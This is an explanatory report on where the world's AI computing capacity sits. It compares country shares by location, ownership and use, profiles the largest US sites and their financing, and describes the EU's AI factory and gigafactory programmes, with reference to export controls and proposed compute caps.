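# The worldwide spread of AI data centres and what it means for limits on computing power

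## What AI computing capacity is and how it is counted by country

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of chips specialised for the arithmetic behind artificial-intelligence models. The processing capacity of those chips is called compute. Companies need compute to train a model, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and then to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Compute is also the most tangible ingredient of AI, because data and algorithms can cross a border on a hard drive, while the chips are expensive, come from very few factories and need power from a grid. Governments have therefore tried to influence AI by controlling compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and some people who worry about AI safety have proposed capping the computing power that anyone may devote to AI.

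Both kinds of limit would be easiest to enforce if nearly all the chips were in one or two countries. But companies and governments are now building AI data centres in Europe, Southeast Asia and the Gulf too, so it matters how much capacity lies outside the United States and China, the two largest investors, and who has authority over it. Published figures are of limited help because they put the US share of the world total anywhere from 40% to 87%, depending on what the compiler counted.

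### Who makes, owns, houses and rents the chips

Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first developed to draw images. Some companies design their own kinds, such as Google's TPU. In a data centre, the chips sit in servers alongside memory and ordinary processors, and fast network links let thousands of chips work on one job. The data centre also has cooling and electrical equipment around the servers.

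Different firms lead in each part of this business, according to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Nvidia and AMD design processors, and companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture them. Dell and HPE build servers. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud computing services, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing over the network. So do neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Colocation companies such as Equinix and DayOne rent out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. The section on Southeast Asia covers DayOne's site in Johor.

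One chip can therefore involve four companies in four countries. Suppose Nvidia, in California, sells a GPU to a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company installs it in a hall owned by a Malaysian landlord and rents it by the hour to an AI developer in China. The developer has remote access, meaning that it uses the chip over a network without ever possessing it. Something similar has reportedly happened, with less reliance on a network. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to build AI models there on advanced Nvidia chips and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the story. The chips in that report would be counted as Malaysia's in statistics based on location.

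### Megawatts, H100-equivalents and TPP

Builders usually announce a site's size in megawatts because they have to secure electricity first. The useful figure is IT power, the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. Builders often don't make clear whether the figure they announce is IT power or the site's total power.

While megawatts measure the power going into a data centre, analysts mostly measure its computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that the industry relied on heavily in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, calculates this capacity by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them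 equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip counts alone are misleading. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of TPUs by Google's partner Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. The capacity shipped doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were faster.

The third unit comes from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP: peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's specification for the fastest version of the H100 lists about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, if one leaves out a shortcut that skips zeros. So

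TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

At 16 bits the chip is half as fast and each operation counts double, so the result is the same. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips uses a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

Getting from megawatts to chips takes one more number. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI reckons that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, once one adds the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. That makes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, and a site with a 100-megawatt grid connection could then run

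100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 H100s.

If the 100 megawatts are IT power, which excludes cooling, the site can hold more chips, perhaps 80,000 to 90,000. World totals give a rough check. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts. That is about 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, close to the H100's own rating, as expected, since Epoch AI bases its power figures on rated chip power. If that figure is doubled to cover overheads, 100 megawatts can support 75,000 H100-equivalents.

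The accuracy of this conversion depends on knowing which chips a site contains. Nvidia's later B200 draws about 1,000 watts and performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as the H100. The same 100-megawatt site could power about 50,000 B200s, equivalent to about 114,000 H100s. That is 60% more computing capacity than H100s would provide with the same electricity. A country that can buy only older or less efficient chips gets less computing capacity from each megawatt.

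How well a chip runs a model depends on its memory and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, as well as its peak speed. Epoch AI built an index that takes memory and data exchange into account, and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore a decent common unit for comparing countries, but they understate how fast the usable supply has grown for agentic inference, which is increasingly important.

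### The rival counts

The easiest figure for journalists to quote is the number of data-centre buildings. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* takes this count from the data-centre directory Cloudscene, and Yanatma's Euronews article *Which country in Europe has the most data centres* lists the figures by country. The United States has 5,427 of these buildings, which is 45% of the world total according to a report by the insurer Allianz Trade, summarised in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

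The World Bank adds up the megawatts in colocation data centres and, separately, the value of cloud services that countries sell abroad. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues list individual large installations of AI chips and sum their peak speed in *GPU Clusters*, a dataset hosted by Epoch AI. Their paper *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the country shares. The newest count, from October 2026, tracks the chips themselves through customs records and appears in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

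| Unit of the count | US share | China's share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings | 45% (5,427) | about 4% (449) | 2025 | Yanatma; Insurance Business |
| Megawatts in colocation sites | nearly 40% | 7% | June 2025 | World Bank |
| Value of cloud exports | 87% | 6% | 2021 | World Bank |
| Peak speed of known AI clusters | about 75% | 15% | March 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
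| AI compute received, from trade and production data | 72% | about 10% | since 2022 | Epoch AI |

Counting data centre buildings is a nearly useless way to measure AI computing capacity. The count puts Germany (529) and the United Kingdom (523) ahead of China, and the whole European Union at 42% of the American number. A server hall that handles a city's bank transactions counts as much as a campus with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In its own report, Stanford warns that the ranking should be read with care, apart from the clear American lead, because the count doesn't measure size or computing capacity. When Epoch AI looked at the performance of GPU clusters in May 2025, Germany's role was marginal.

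Colocation megawatts at least account for the size of each site. But they cover only space for rent, which leaves out the campuses that companies build for themselves, a large part of the AI build-out. They also combine AI chips with ordinary servers. Both flaws probably push the US share down. Cloud export figures cover only computing sold across borders, so they miss everything a country uses at home. They also miss much of the cross-border selling. The World Bank notes that recorded US exports of cloud and data-storage services came to $8.3 billion in 2023, about 4% of the revenue of the three big American providers. The 87% is good evidence that other countries depend on American suppliers, but it is not a share of capacity.

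Pilz and colleagues try to measure AI compute directly, using public information on each cluster, and estimate that they have found only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance. They think the overall distribution is still broadly representative, but that is harder to believe for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Careless reuse has also introduced errors that aren't in the original data. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a TRG Datacenters ranking drawn from Epoch AI's cluster data, credits the United States alone with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than double Epoch AI's estimate of the entire world's stock at the start of 2026. The most likely explanation is that TRG added planned sites to working ones.

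Customs records can be used to count AI chips by country without relying on data centre announcements. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei, explains that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so trade records show where they go next. Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes for itself. China's share of the world total depends on the unit used. The same report gives it as about 18% by number of chips but about 10% by computing performance, because China relies more on slower models.

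Dishonest paperwork is the main weakness in counts by country. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all Chinese compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A count that missed all of this compute would put China's share of the world total at about 7% instead of 10%, which would seriously understate China's capacity but only slightly understate the world's.

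Epoch AI also keeps a directory of individual sites, which it compiles from satellite images and permits. In July 2026, the directory held just over 60 sites, three of them Chinese, with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By September, it held 86 sites and covered 44% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The directory is valuable for studying particular sites, but it can't yet show trends between countries. While coverage is growing this fast, a country's total may jump simply because researchers have examined more of its sites.

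The customs count deserves the most weight in judging where AI chips are. The cluster data support it, since they have quite different flaws yet give a US share within a few percentage points of the customs figure. About 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and other countries share about 18%.

### On a country's soil, in its companies' hands, or at its people's disposal

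The figures above count compute by location, but it can also be counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is close to the US share by location, but it covers a different set of chips, because American hyperscalers commonly build abroad and some of the 71% is in other countries. The five also exclude American owners such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, so the share owned by all US companies must be higher.

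Use is the hardest of the three to measure, and no dataset here attempts it by country. Even within the United States, owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI counts those chips under the cloud companies in its ownership data. Across borders, a country's companies can use more or less compute than the country's figures show. A French firm that rents GPUs in Virginia uses compute that French statistics don't include, and a Chinese company that rents in Malaysia has access to more than China's territory or purchases would suggest. Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips sold to companies in mainland China, but excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds.

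In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examined how the ranking of countries changes when different meanings of national AI computing capacity are separated. For each country, they looked at how much AI compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They surveyed the offerings of nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centres.

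ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips, spread over 33 countries. The EU had 27 of these regions, the United States 26, China 22 and the rest of the world 57. Judged by territory, compute looks widely dispersed, although Brazil was the only South American country included and South Africa the only African one, and nine of the 33 countries had chips suited only to inference. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also meet the second condition, that a domestic company must operate the data centre. Europe fails the third condition because, as the World Bank points out with reference to the study, it has no AI accelerator chips of its own. Nvidia supplied most of the chips in the census, and most of those were made in Taiwan.

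The count of 26 American regions out of 132 and the 72% from customs records can both be right, because the census counts a region once whether it holds a few hundred GPUs or a hundred thousand. The census also covers only public clouds, so it omits the chips of Meta, which has no cloud division, and, as its compilers acknowledge, those of small local providers. It does show clearly how much shorter the list of countries becomes when they are counted by who operates the machines. Hawkins and colleagues don't claim that one level is the right one. A government that fears losing access in a crisis may care most about having data centres on its territory, and it then has to accept their demands on its power, water and land.

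Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, put a size on the second level. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory, and also over its own nationals abroad, companies included. An American firm that runs a data centre in Norway is therefore subject to two governments. The team collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and weighted them by investment. American companies operated 48% of the value, and 56% of the value in projects with a reported AI purpose. Confirmed domestic operators had 11%. To estimate how far US authority could reach, the team added this to an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54% of capacity is on American soil:

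0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76, or with the AI figure 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.56) ≈ 0.80.

This result calls for caution because Synergy's 54% covers hyperscale data centres of all kinds, not AI specifically. The team also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and found no operator for 36% of the investment. The lack of an AI-specific figure makes little difference, though. The same calculation gives about 82% for AI if it uses the customs-based shares instead (72% in the United States, 18% outside the United States and China) and assumes that American firms run nothing in China.

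Legal authority may not amount to control. Richardson and colleagues call these claims "jurisdictional hooks" and stress that they can overlap, and that enforcing one depends on the company's cooperation and usually on negotiation with the host country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) sorts positions in the AI supply chain by where a company has its headquarters and by where the work takes place. Swiss-based companies have nine such positions and Swiss territory has one, while Vietnam's companies have one and its territory has four. Liu and Turobov consider neither link enough to establish that the government is in control.

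### More chips everywhere, but perhaps not a larger share

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a country can fall in the rankings and still have several times the compute it had the year before. Applying the 18% share outside the United States and China to the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 gives 2.7 million. The same share a year earlier would have been around 800,000. In absolute terms, AI compute has spread, and it would have done so even if every country's share had stayed the same.

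If anything, new AI compute has become more concentrated in the United States. The country received 72% of the AI compute added since 2022, but 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026, according to the Taipei report on Epoch AI's figures. The rest of the world, including China, received the other 22% in that half-year. The rising share of the five big American owners is consistent with this. But half a year is a short time, and simultaneous deliveries to a few very large American campuses could account for much of the shift. It could also reverse when projects now under construction in the Gulf and Europe start to receive their chips.

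The purpose of a limit determines which of the two trends matters. Export controls that aim to preserve an American lead over China concern relative amounts of compute, which the growth of other countries' data centres has changed little. A safety cap concerns absolute amounts, because if some quantity of compute is dangerous in the wrong hands, it remains dangerous when the United States has ten times as much. The 2.7 million H100-equivalents outside the two largest investors are already a lot of hardware to track.

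## The United States: the largest build-out and its growing number of owners

The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI has found are all in the United States, and a different company owns the chips in each. Together they account for 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at the 99 sites now in Epoch AI's directory.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Chips | Cost ($ billion) | Chip owner | User |
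|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | Nvidia B200, B300 | about 47 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon Trainium2 | 39.3 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 31.2 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | mostly Nvidia | about 26 | Meta | Meta |
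| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Nvidia B200 | 24.1 | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Cursor makes a coding tool, and Stargate is OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme. Colossus 2 and Abilene together hold about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all countries other than the United States and China combined had in January 2026.

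The cost figures are evidently power estimates multiplied by a standard rate, not records of what anyone paid. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts, and its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives $39.3 billion for 1,037. Both work out at $37.9 million per megawatt, as do the directory's other sites. The table's figures for Colossus 2 and Prometheus apply the same rate to their latest power estimates. Amazon probably pays less for chips it designs itself than it would pay Nvidia, so the New Carlisle figure may well be too high.

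New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less compute, because the Trainium2 does less work per watt than Nvidia's newer chips.

About a quarter of the capacity counted at Abilene depends on an estimated completion date. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, to its customer. Epoch AI counts the last two as running from 1 November because in March they looked about seven months from completion.

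Two sites under construction would be much larger than all five. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects growth from 369 megawatts to 2,263 by the second quarter of 2028, with 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has no working chips yet, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2,064 megawatts and 5.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. Both dates are uncertain, because the Wisconsin one assumes that nine buildings will take an average of two years each, and the Louisiana one depends on when the local utility finishes its gas turbines.

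### More kinds of owner

Hyperscalers still own most American AI compute, but other companies now have sites of the same size. Although there are more owners than before, the share held by the five biggest has risen.

Oracle, one of those five, is best known for database software. Oracle (2026) reported that it had added 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the quarter that ended in August, and had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI customers since the previous quarter. It doesn't pay for all of this hardware itself. In some contracts the customer prepays for the GPUs, and in others the customer buys them and supplies them to Oracle. Oracle reported that the two kinds of contract total $75 billion. AI companies that supply their own GPUs may still own some of the machines in Oracle's data centres.

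Neoclouds own large sites too. Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in Denton, Texas, by mid-2026. Microsoft, a hyperscaler, rents another CoreWeave site, Helios. Epoch AI lists Fluidstack, a smaller neocloud, as the owner at Lake Mariner in New York State, and Anthropic as one of the users. The figure for that site rose from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents in a single update at the end of October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

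SpaceXAI develops its own AI models but also rents computing capacity to competitors. It built Colossus 1 in Memphis, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of that site's capacity, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists as 276,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also uses part of Colossus 2. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is listed as the owner of two Stargate sites under construction in Ohio and Texas.

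Infrastructure funds mostly own the buildings and power equipment, which last for decades, and leave the chips to the tenant. Hyperion is one example.

### Hyperion from the land to the tenant

Meta's Hyperion campus stands on a 2,250-acre site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, that used to be Franklin Farm, according to *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, an announcement by the state's economic development agency, Opportunity Louisiana. *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Meta later bought about 1,400 acres next door. *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center* (Jain) lists Turner, DPR and Mortenson as the general contractors. The utility Entergy Louisiana is building gas plants to power the site.

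Most of the money comes from outside Meta. In October 2025 the company formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to finance, build and operate the campus, at a development cost of up to $27 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta holds only 20% of the project and will start paying rent in 2029, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Epoch AI expects Meta to own all the chips and be their only user.

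Published costs for Hyperion range from $10 billion to $78 billion. The $10 billion figure comes from the state's first announcement. A later one, Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, gives more than $50 billion and 5 gigawatts of IT capacity. Epoch AI's figure of $78.2 billion includes chips but covers only the 2 gigawatts of power it expects by 2029. Blue Owl's $27 billion most likely excludes chips.

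Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built the Abilene site, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion there, and Microsoft is now listed as the owner and user of the new buildings.

### Spending in 2026 and the autumn squeeze

Four companies pay for most of this construction. Fitzgerald collects their forecasts for capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.

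| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October forecasts add up to $720–740 billion. Oracle, whose financial year ends in May, spent about $55 billion in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web. These figures cover more than American AI construction, because they are worldwide totals and Amazon's include warehouses. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about 65% of its third-quarter spending. The figures also leave out a good deal of spending. Meta's partners, for example, are due to pay 80% of the expected $41 billion cost of its shared projects in Louisiana and Texas, and that money shouldn't appear in Meta's capital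 spending.

The four companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits and have plenty left over, but that surplus is shrinking fast. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Investors reacted badly, although Microsoft's shares rose. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day at the end of October, and Amazon's shares fell by about 7% after its results (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

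Companies that build with borrowed money have been under the most financial pressure. *AI债务融资激增* (2026) ("AI debt financing surges"), on the Chinese financial site JRJ, reported on 29 October that yields on a series of AI infrastructure bonds and loans had reached double digits. The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, SpaceX and Broadcom against default had risen to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers. Musk warned that hundreds of neoclouds could fail. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer bond investors big concessions to raise the money, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

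Credit conditions seem to have worsened in November, after the Nasdaq share index fell more than 10% from its peak. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) relays a Reuters report that banks were tightening loan terms even where a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, and adds that neoclouds had shelved bond sales. The site describes its staff as AI-assisted, so this is weaker evidence than the October reports, though it is consistent with them.

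So far the squeeze has raised borrowing costs more than it has slowed construction. The big technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the same week as the JRJ article. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. Oracle had raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in fiscal 2026, and it sold another $20 billion of shares over the summer, before the worst of the decline. If credit stays expensive, neoclouds and small developers are the most likely to lose out, and ownership would shift back towards companies that can still borrow cheaply.

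### What decides where a company builds

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses a financial model to compare what the same hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre would be worth to a hyperscaler in each of ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion. The model accounts for the cost of servers, construction and on-site power; running costs (electricity, maintenance and staff); taxes; the time from project approval to running chips; and revenue over twelve years.

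The model can then change one input at a time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list how much value the American data centre would lose in each case:

| Change | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| 12-month delay | 543 |
| Electricity at double the price | 441 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Moderate tariff on servers | 172 |
| No upfront tax deduction for equipment | 61 |
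| Hot climate, which raises cooling costs | 60 |

Construction time matters most because the site earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a year's delay postpones over $2 billion of revenue. The loss is much smaller than that, because most of the revenue still arrives later and the owner usually doesn't receive the chips until near the end of construction. Electricity matters less because it costs less than 5% of revenue in the model's baseline. Land and labour hardly matter, since servers make up about 80% of the upfront cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

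Companies therefore go where they can get power soonest. The model uses times from approval to operation of 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first, with a value 3.5% higher than that of the United States, which is second. Finland, Canada and India come next, and Germany is last. A year's delay would drop the United States to fifth.

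This ranking excludes the effects of the war with Iran. With a six-month delay, more expensive construction and war insurance, the UAE would fall 1.7% below the United States. A long war would put it 7.8% below, in sixth place.

Based on the model's figures, speed seems to explain less of the UAE's lead than Phillips-Robins and colleagues imply. The 3.5% lead is worth about $350 million. In the model, a three-month delay costs $178 million, so a two-month head start should be worth only about $120 million. The rest must have another source, perhaps lower taxes. Speed is a much better explanation for Germany, where the 18-month gap alone would cost almost 9% of the value. The losses also rise unevenly. The first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million, and the six after that $334 million. This is a reason to trust the order of the factors more than the amounts.

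The model assumes that the owner pays out of its own free cash flow, but three of the four biggest spenders no longer had any in the third quarter. A neocloud that borrows at 10% or more loses more from each month of delay, because interest accrues while the site earns nothing, so it has an even stronger reason to choose a location where it can open sooner. The model's listed inputs also leave out export licences, though a Gulf site with power earns nothing if it doesn't have permission to import chips.

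The speed of the American build-out depends heavily on gas. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, so many developers generate electricity on site, which can let them open a year or more sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without this option American timelines would look more like Germany's. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a site where workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025 and 278,000 H100-equivalents were running by October. The site's gas turbines stand just over the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there.

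That advantage could shrink. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028. Data centres also face local opposition. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres, and Epoch AI notes opposition to the Stargate site in Michigan.

### Whether more owners make restriction harder at home

If the US government wanted to limit who may use large amounts of compute on American soil, or for what, each new owner would give it another company to license and inspect, and another set of contracts to read. Some owners are hard to identify. QTS, a data-centre developer, is building a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, for which Epoch AI projects 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The directory did not name Meta as the owner of the chips until the end of October 2026, and it still marks that as speculative. Epoch AI explains in its methodology that satellite images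 can leave both the chip owner and the user unclear. Users can also change much faster than buildings. Colossus 1, for example, had a different user by June than it had in April.

Outside researchers have to work from pictures and permits, but a government can demand the contracts. All of these sites, including SoftBank's, are under US jurisdiction, as is Lake Mariner, where Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as a user alongside Anthropic. Large companies already disclose a lot when they want to raise money from investors. For example, SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing gave the number of processors in each phase of Colossus 2 and the power they draw.

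The number of parties is also manageable. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data on large sites listed nine owners in the United States: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SoftBank and SpaceXAI. Five American sites had no named owner. Even if Musk's hundreds of neoclouds are all American, there would be far fewer parties than the more than 4,000 banks US regulators supervise.

There are fewer big users than owners. OpenAI or Anthropic is a confirmed or likely user at four of the five largest sites. Anthropic alone uses chips that belong to Amazon, SpaceXAI and, at least in the mid-2026 data, Fluidstack. A rule about training very large models could apply to the developer, wherever it rents chips, with its reports checked against the owners' records. Having more owners could even help enforcement, since a developer that lied about its computing would need several suppliers to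 go along with the lie.

The growing number of owners makes computing power harder to limit in two ways. First, a neocloud that rents a few hundred GPUs each to many companies is much harder to monitor than Oracle, which signed contracts worth over $8 billion each with four AI customers in a single quarter. Second, a rule that left chips idle would now hurt bondholders, funds and utilities as well as technology companies, and all of them can lobby against it. Legal authority also has no effect until someone uses it, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 exempts firms headquartered in the United States.

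If many neoclouds failed around the same time, any regulator would find it harder to track their chips. The chips would pass to creditors, who have no use for them and would want to sell quickly. The regulator would then have to trace the buyers through companies that were laying off their staff.

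## The European Union's AI factories and gigafactories

The European Union is using public money to help build large AI sites that its own companies might not build alone. In the United States, by contrast, private companies decide what to build and pay for it themselves. An EU body, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), is in charge of two programmes, AI factories and AI gigafactories. AI factories are publicly led centres built around supercomputers, and some are already running. AI gigafactories, none of which exists yet, would be several times larger, and companies would lead the projects and pay most of the cost.

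### The AI factories and JUPITER

EuroHPC JU pools money from the EU and 38 participating countries to buy supercomputers and gives researchers and companies time on them. An AI factory combines such a machine with staff who help people use it. There are to be 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas", with free help for start-ups and small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides from a June briefing for bidders, puts the total investment at €2.6 billion in 16 countries. That is less than €140 million per factory, while each of the five largest American sites cost an estimated $24 billion or more.

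The most powerful machine now running is JUPITER, in Jülich in western Germany. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, so it amounts to roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER came fifth in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. The ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because it tests the high-precision arithmetic that scientists need for simulations, and most owners of the largest AI clusters don't enter them. Colossus 2 has about 60 times as many H100-equivalents as JUPITER.

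A second machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027. It will use AMD chips, so both of Europe's flagship public machines will depend on American AI chips.

### From four planned sites to seven

In Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a planned €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. An informal call that spring drew 76 expressions of interest, and in September von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming". The EU later raised the number of sites it would support to seven because of this interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

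Expressions of interest were not binding, and the EU still needed a legal basis for funding. Council Regulation 2026/150, in force since 20 January 2026, provided one and allowed two kinds of support, which EuroHPC JU explained in a set of answers for governments. The EU and the host country could pay part of the cost of the computing equipment upfront, or they could commit to buying computing time and pay for it over about five years once the site was running. Either way, they would receive a share of the site's capacity.

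The regulation also required each government to commit its share before the call for bids opened. A government that hadn't yet passed its 2026 budget could commit provisionally and confirm six weeks before the deadline. In March 2026 a group of AI associations warned EuroHPC JU that this timetable would be hard for countries whose budgets were already fixed. EuroHPC JU had hoped to open the call as early as February, but opened it on 30 July.

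### The terms of the tender

The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from national governments, for up to seven gigafactories. The EU expects at least €20 billion more from private sources. Eighteen of the 27 member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU information site. The signatories include France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, but not the Netherlands, Belgium or Austria.

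There are two lots, one for medium-sized sites and one for large ones, and each site grows in two phases.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum chips in phase one (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips in phase two (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project in phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
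| Further EU money per project in phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Ceiling per project, including national money | €1 billion | €2 billion |

The chip numbers come from the June slides, which EuroHPC JU marked as preliminary. They fit the final terms, which require a Lot 1 site to start with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory and later reach three times that number. JUPITER's 24,000 chips are close to the 25,000 on the slides.

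The target is easier to reach than the one von der Leyen announced because it is counted in H100-equivalents. About 44,000 of Nvidia's B200s could meet the requirement of 100,000 H100-equivalents, if EuroHPC JU's index rates chips similarly to Epoch AI's.

The headline sum is what the EU and governments would pay if every project reached its ceiling:

(4 × €1 billion) + (3 × €2 billion) = €10 billion.

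At most a fifth of this funding is secure. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget for phase one, and national governments have to match that amount. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the long-term budget starting in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed on. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) made the same point when the call opened.

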